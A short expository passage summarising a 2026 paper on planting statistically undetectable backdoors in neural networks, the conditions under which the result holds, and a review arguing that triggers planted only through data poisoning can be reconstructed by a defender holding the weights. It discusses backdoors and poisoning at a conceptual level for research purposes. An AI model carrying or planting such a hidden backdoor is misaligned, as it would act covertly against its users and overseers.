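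In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) claim that an attacker can plant backdoors that are almost impossible to detect statistically, even with access to all the weights. Their claim covers networks with discrete inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses them, and later layers that neither enlarge nor shrink differences too much. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they also show that nobody without the attacker's secret could exploit the backdoor. The secret lets its owner find very different inputs that receive nearly the same output. It doesn't send triggered inputs to a chosen class, so the theorem doesn't establish that a backdoor of the kind discussed here could escape every test of the logits.

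In a review of this theory, Khilar notes that the proofs concern attackers who construct the weights themselves. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that attackers who can only poison the training data can plant only triggers that the network can learn from examples, and that a defender who has the weights can reconstruct such a trigger.
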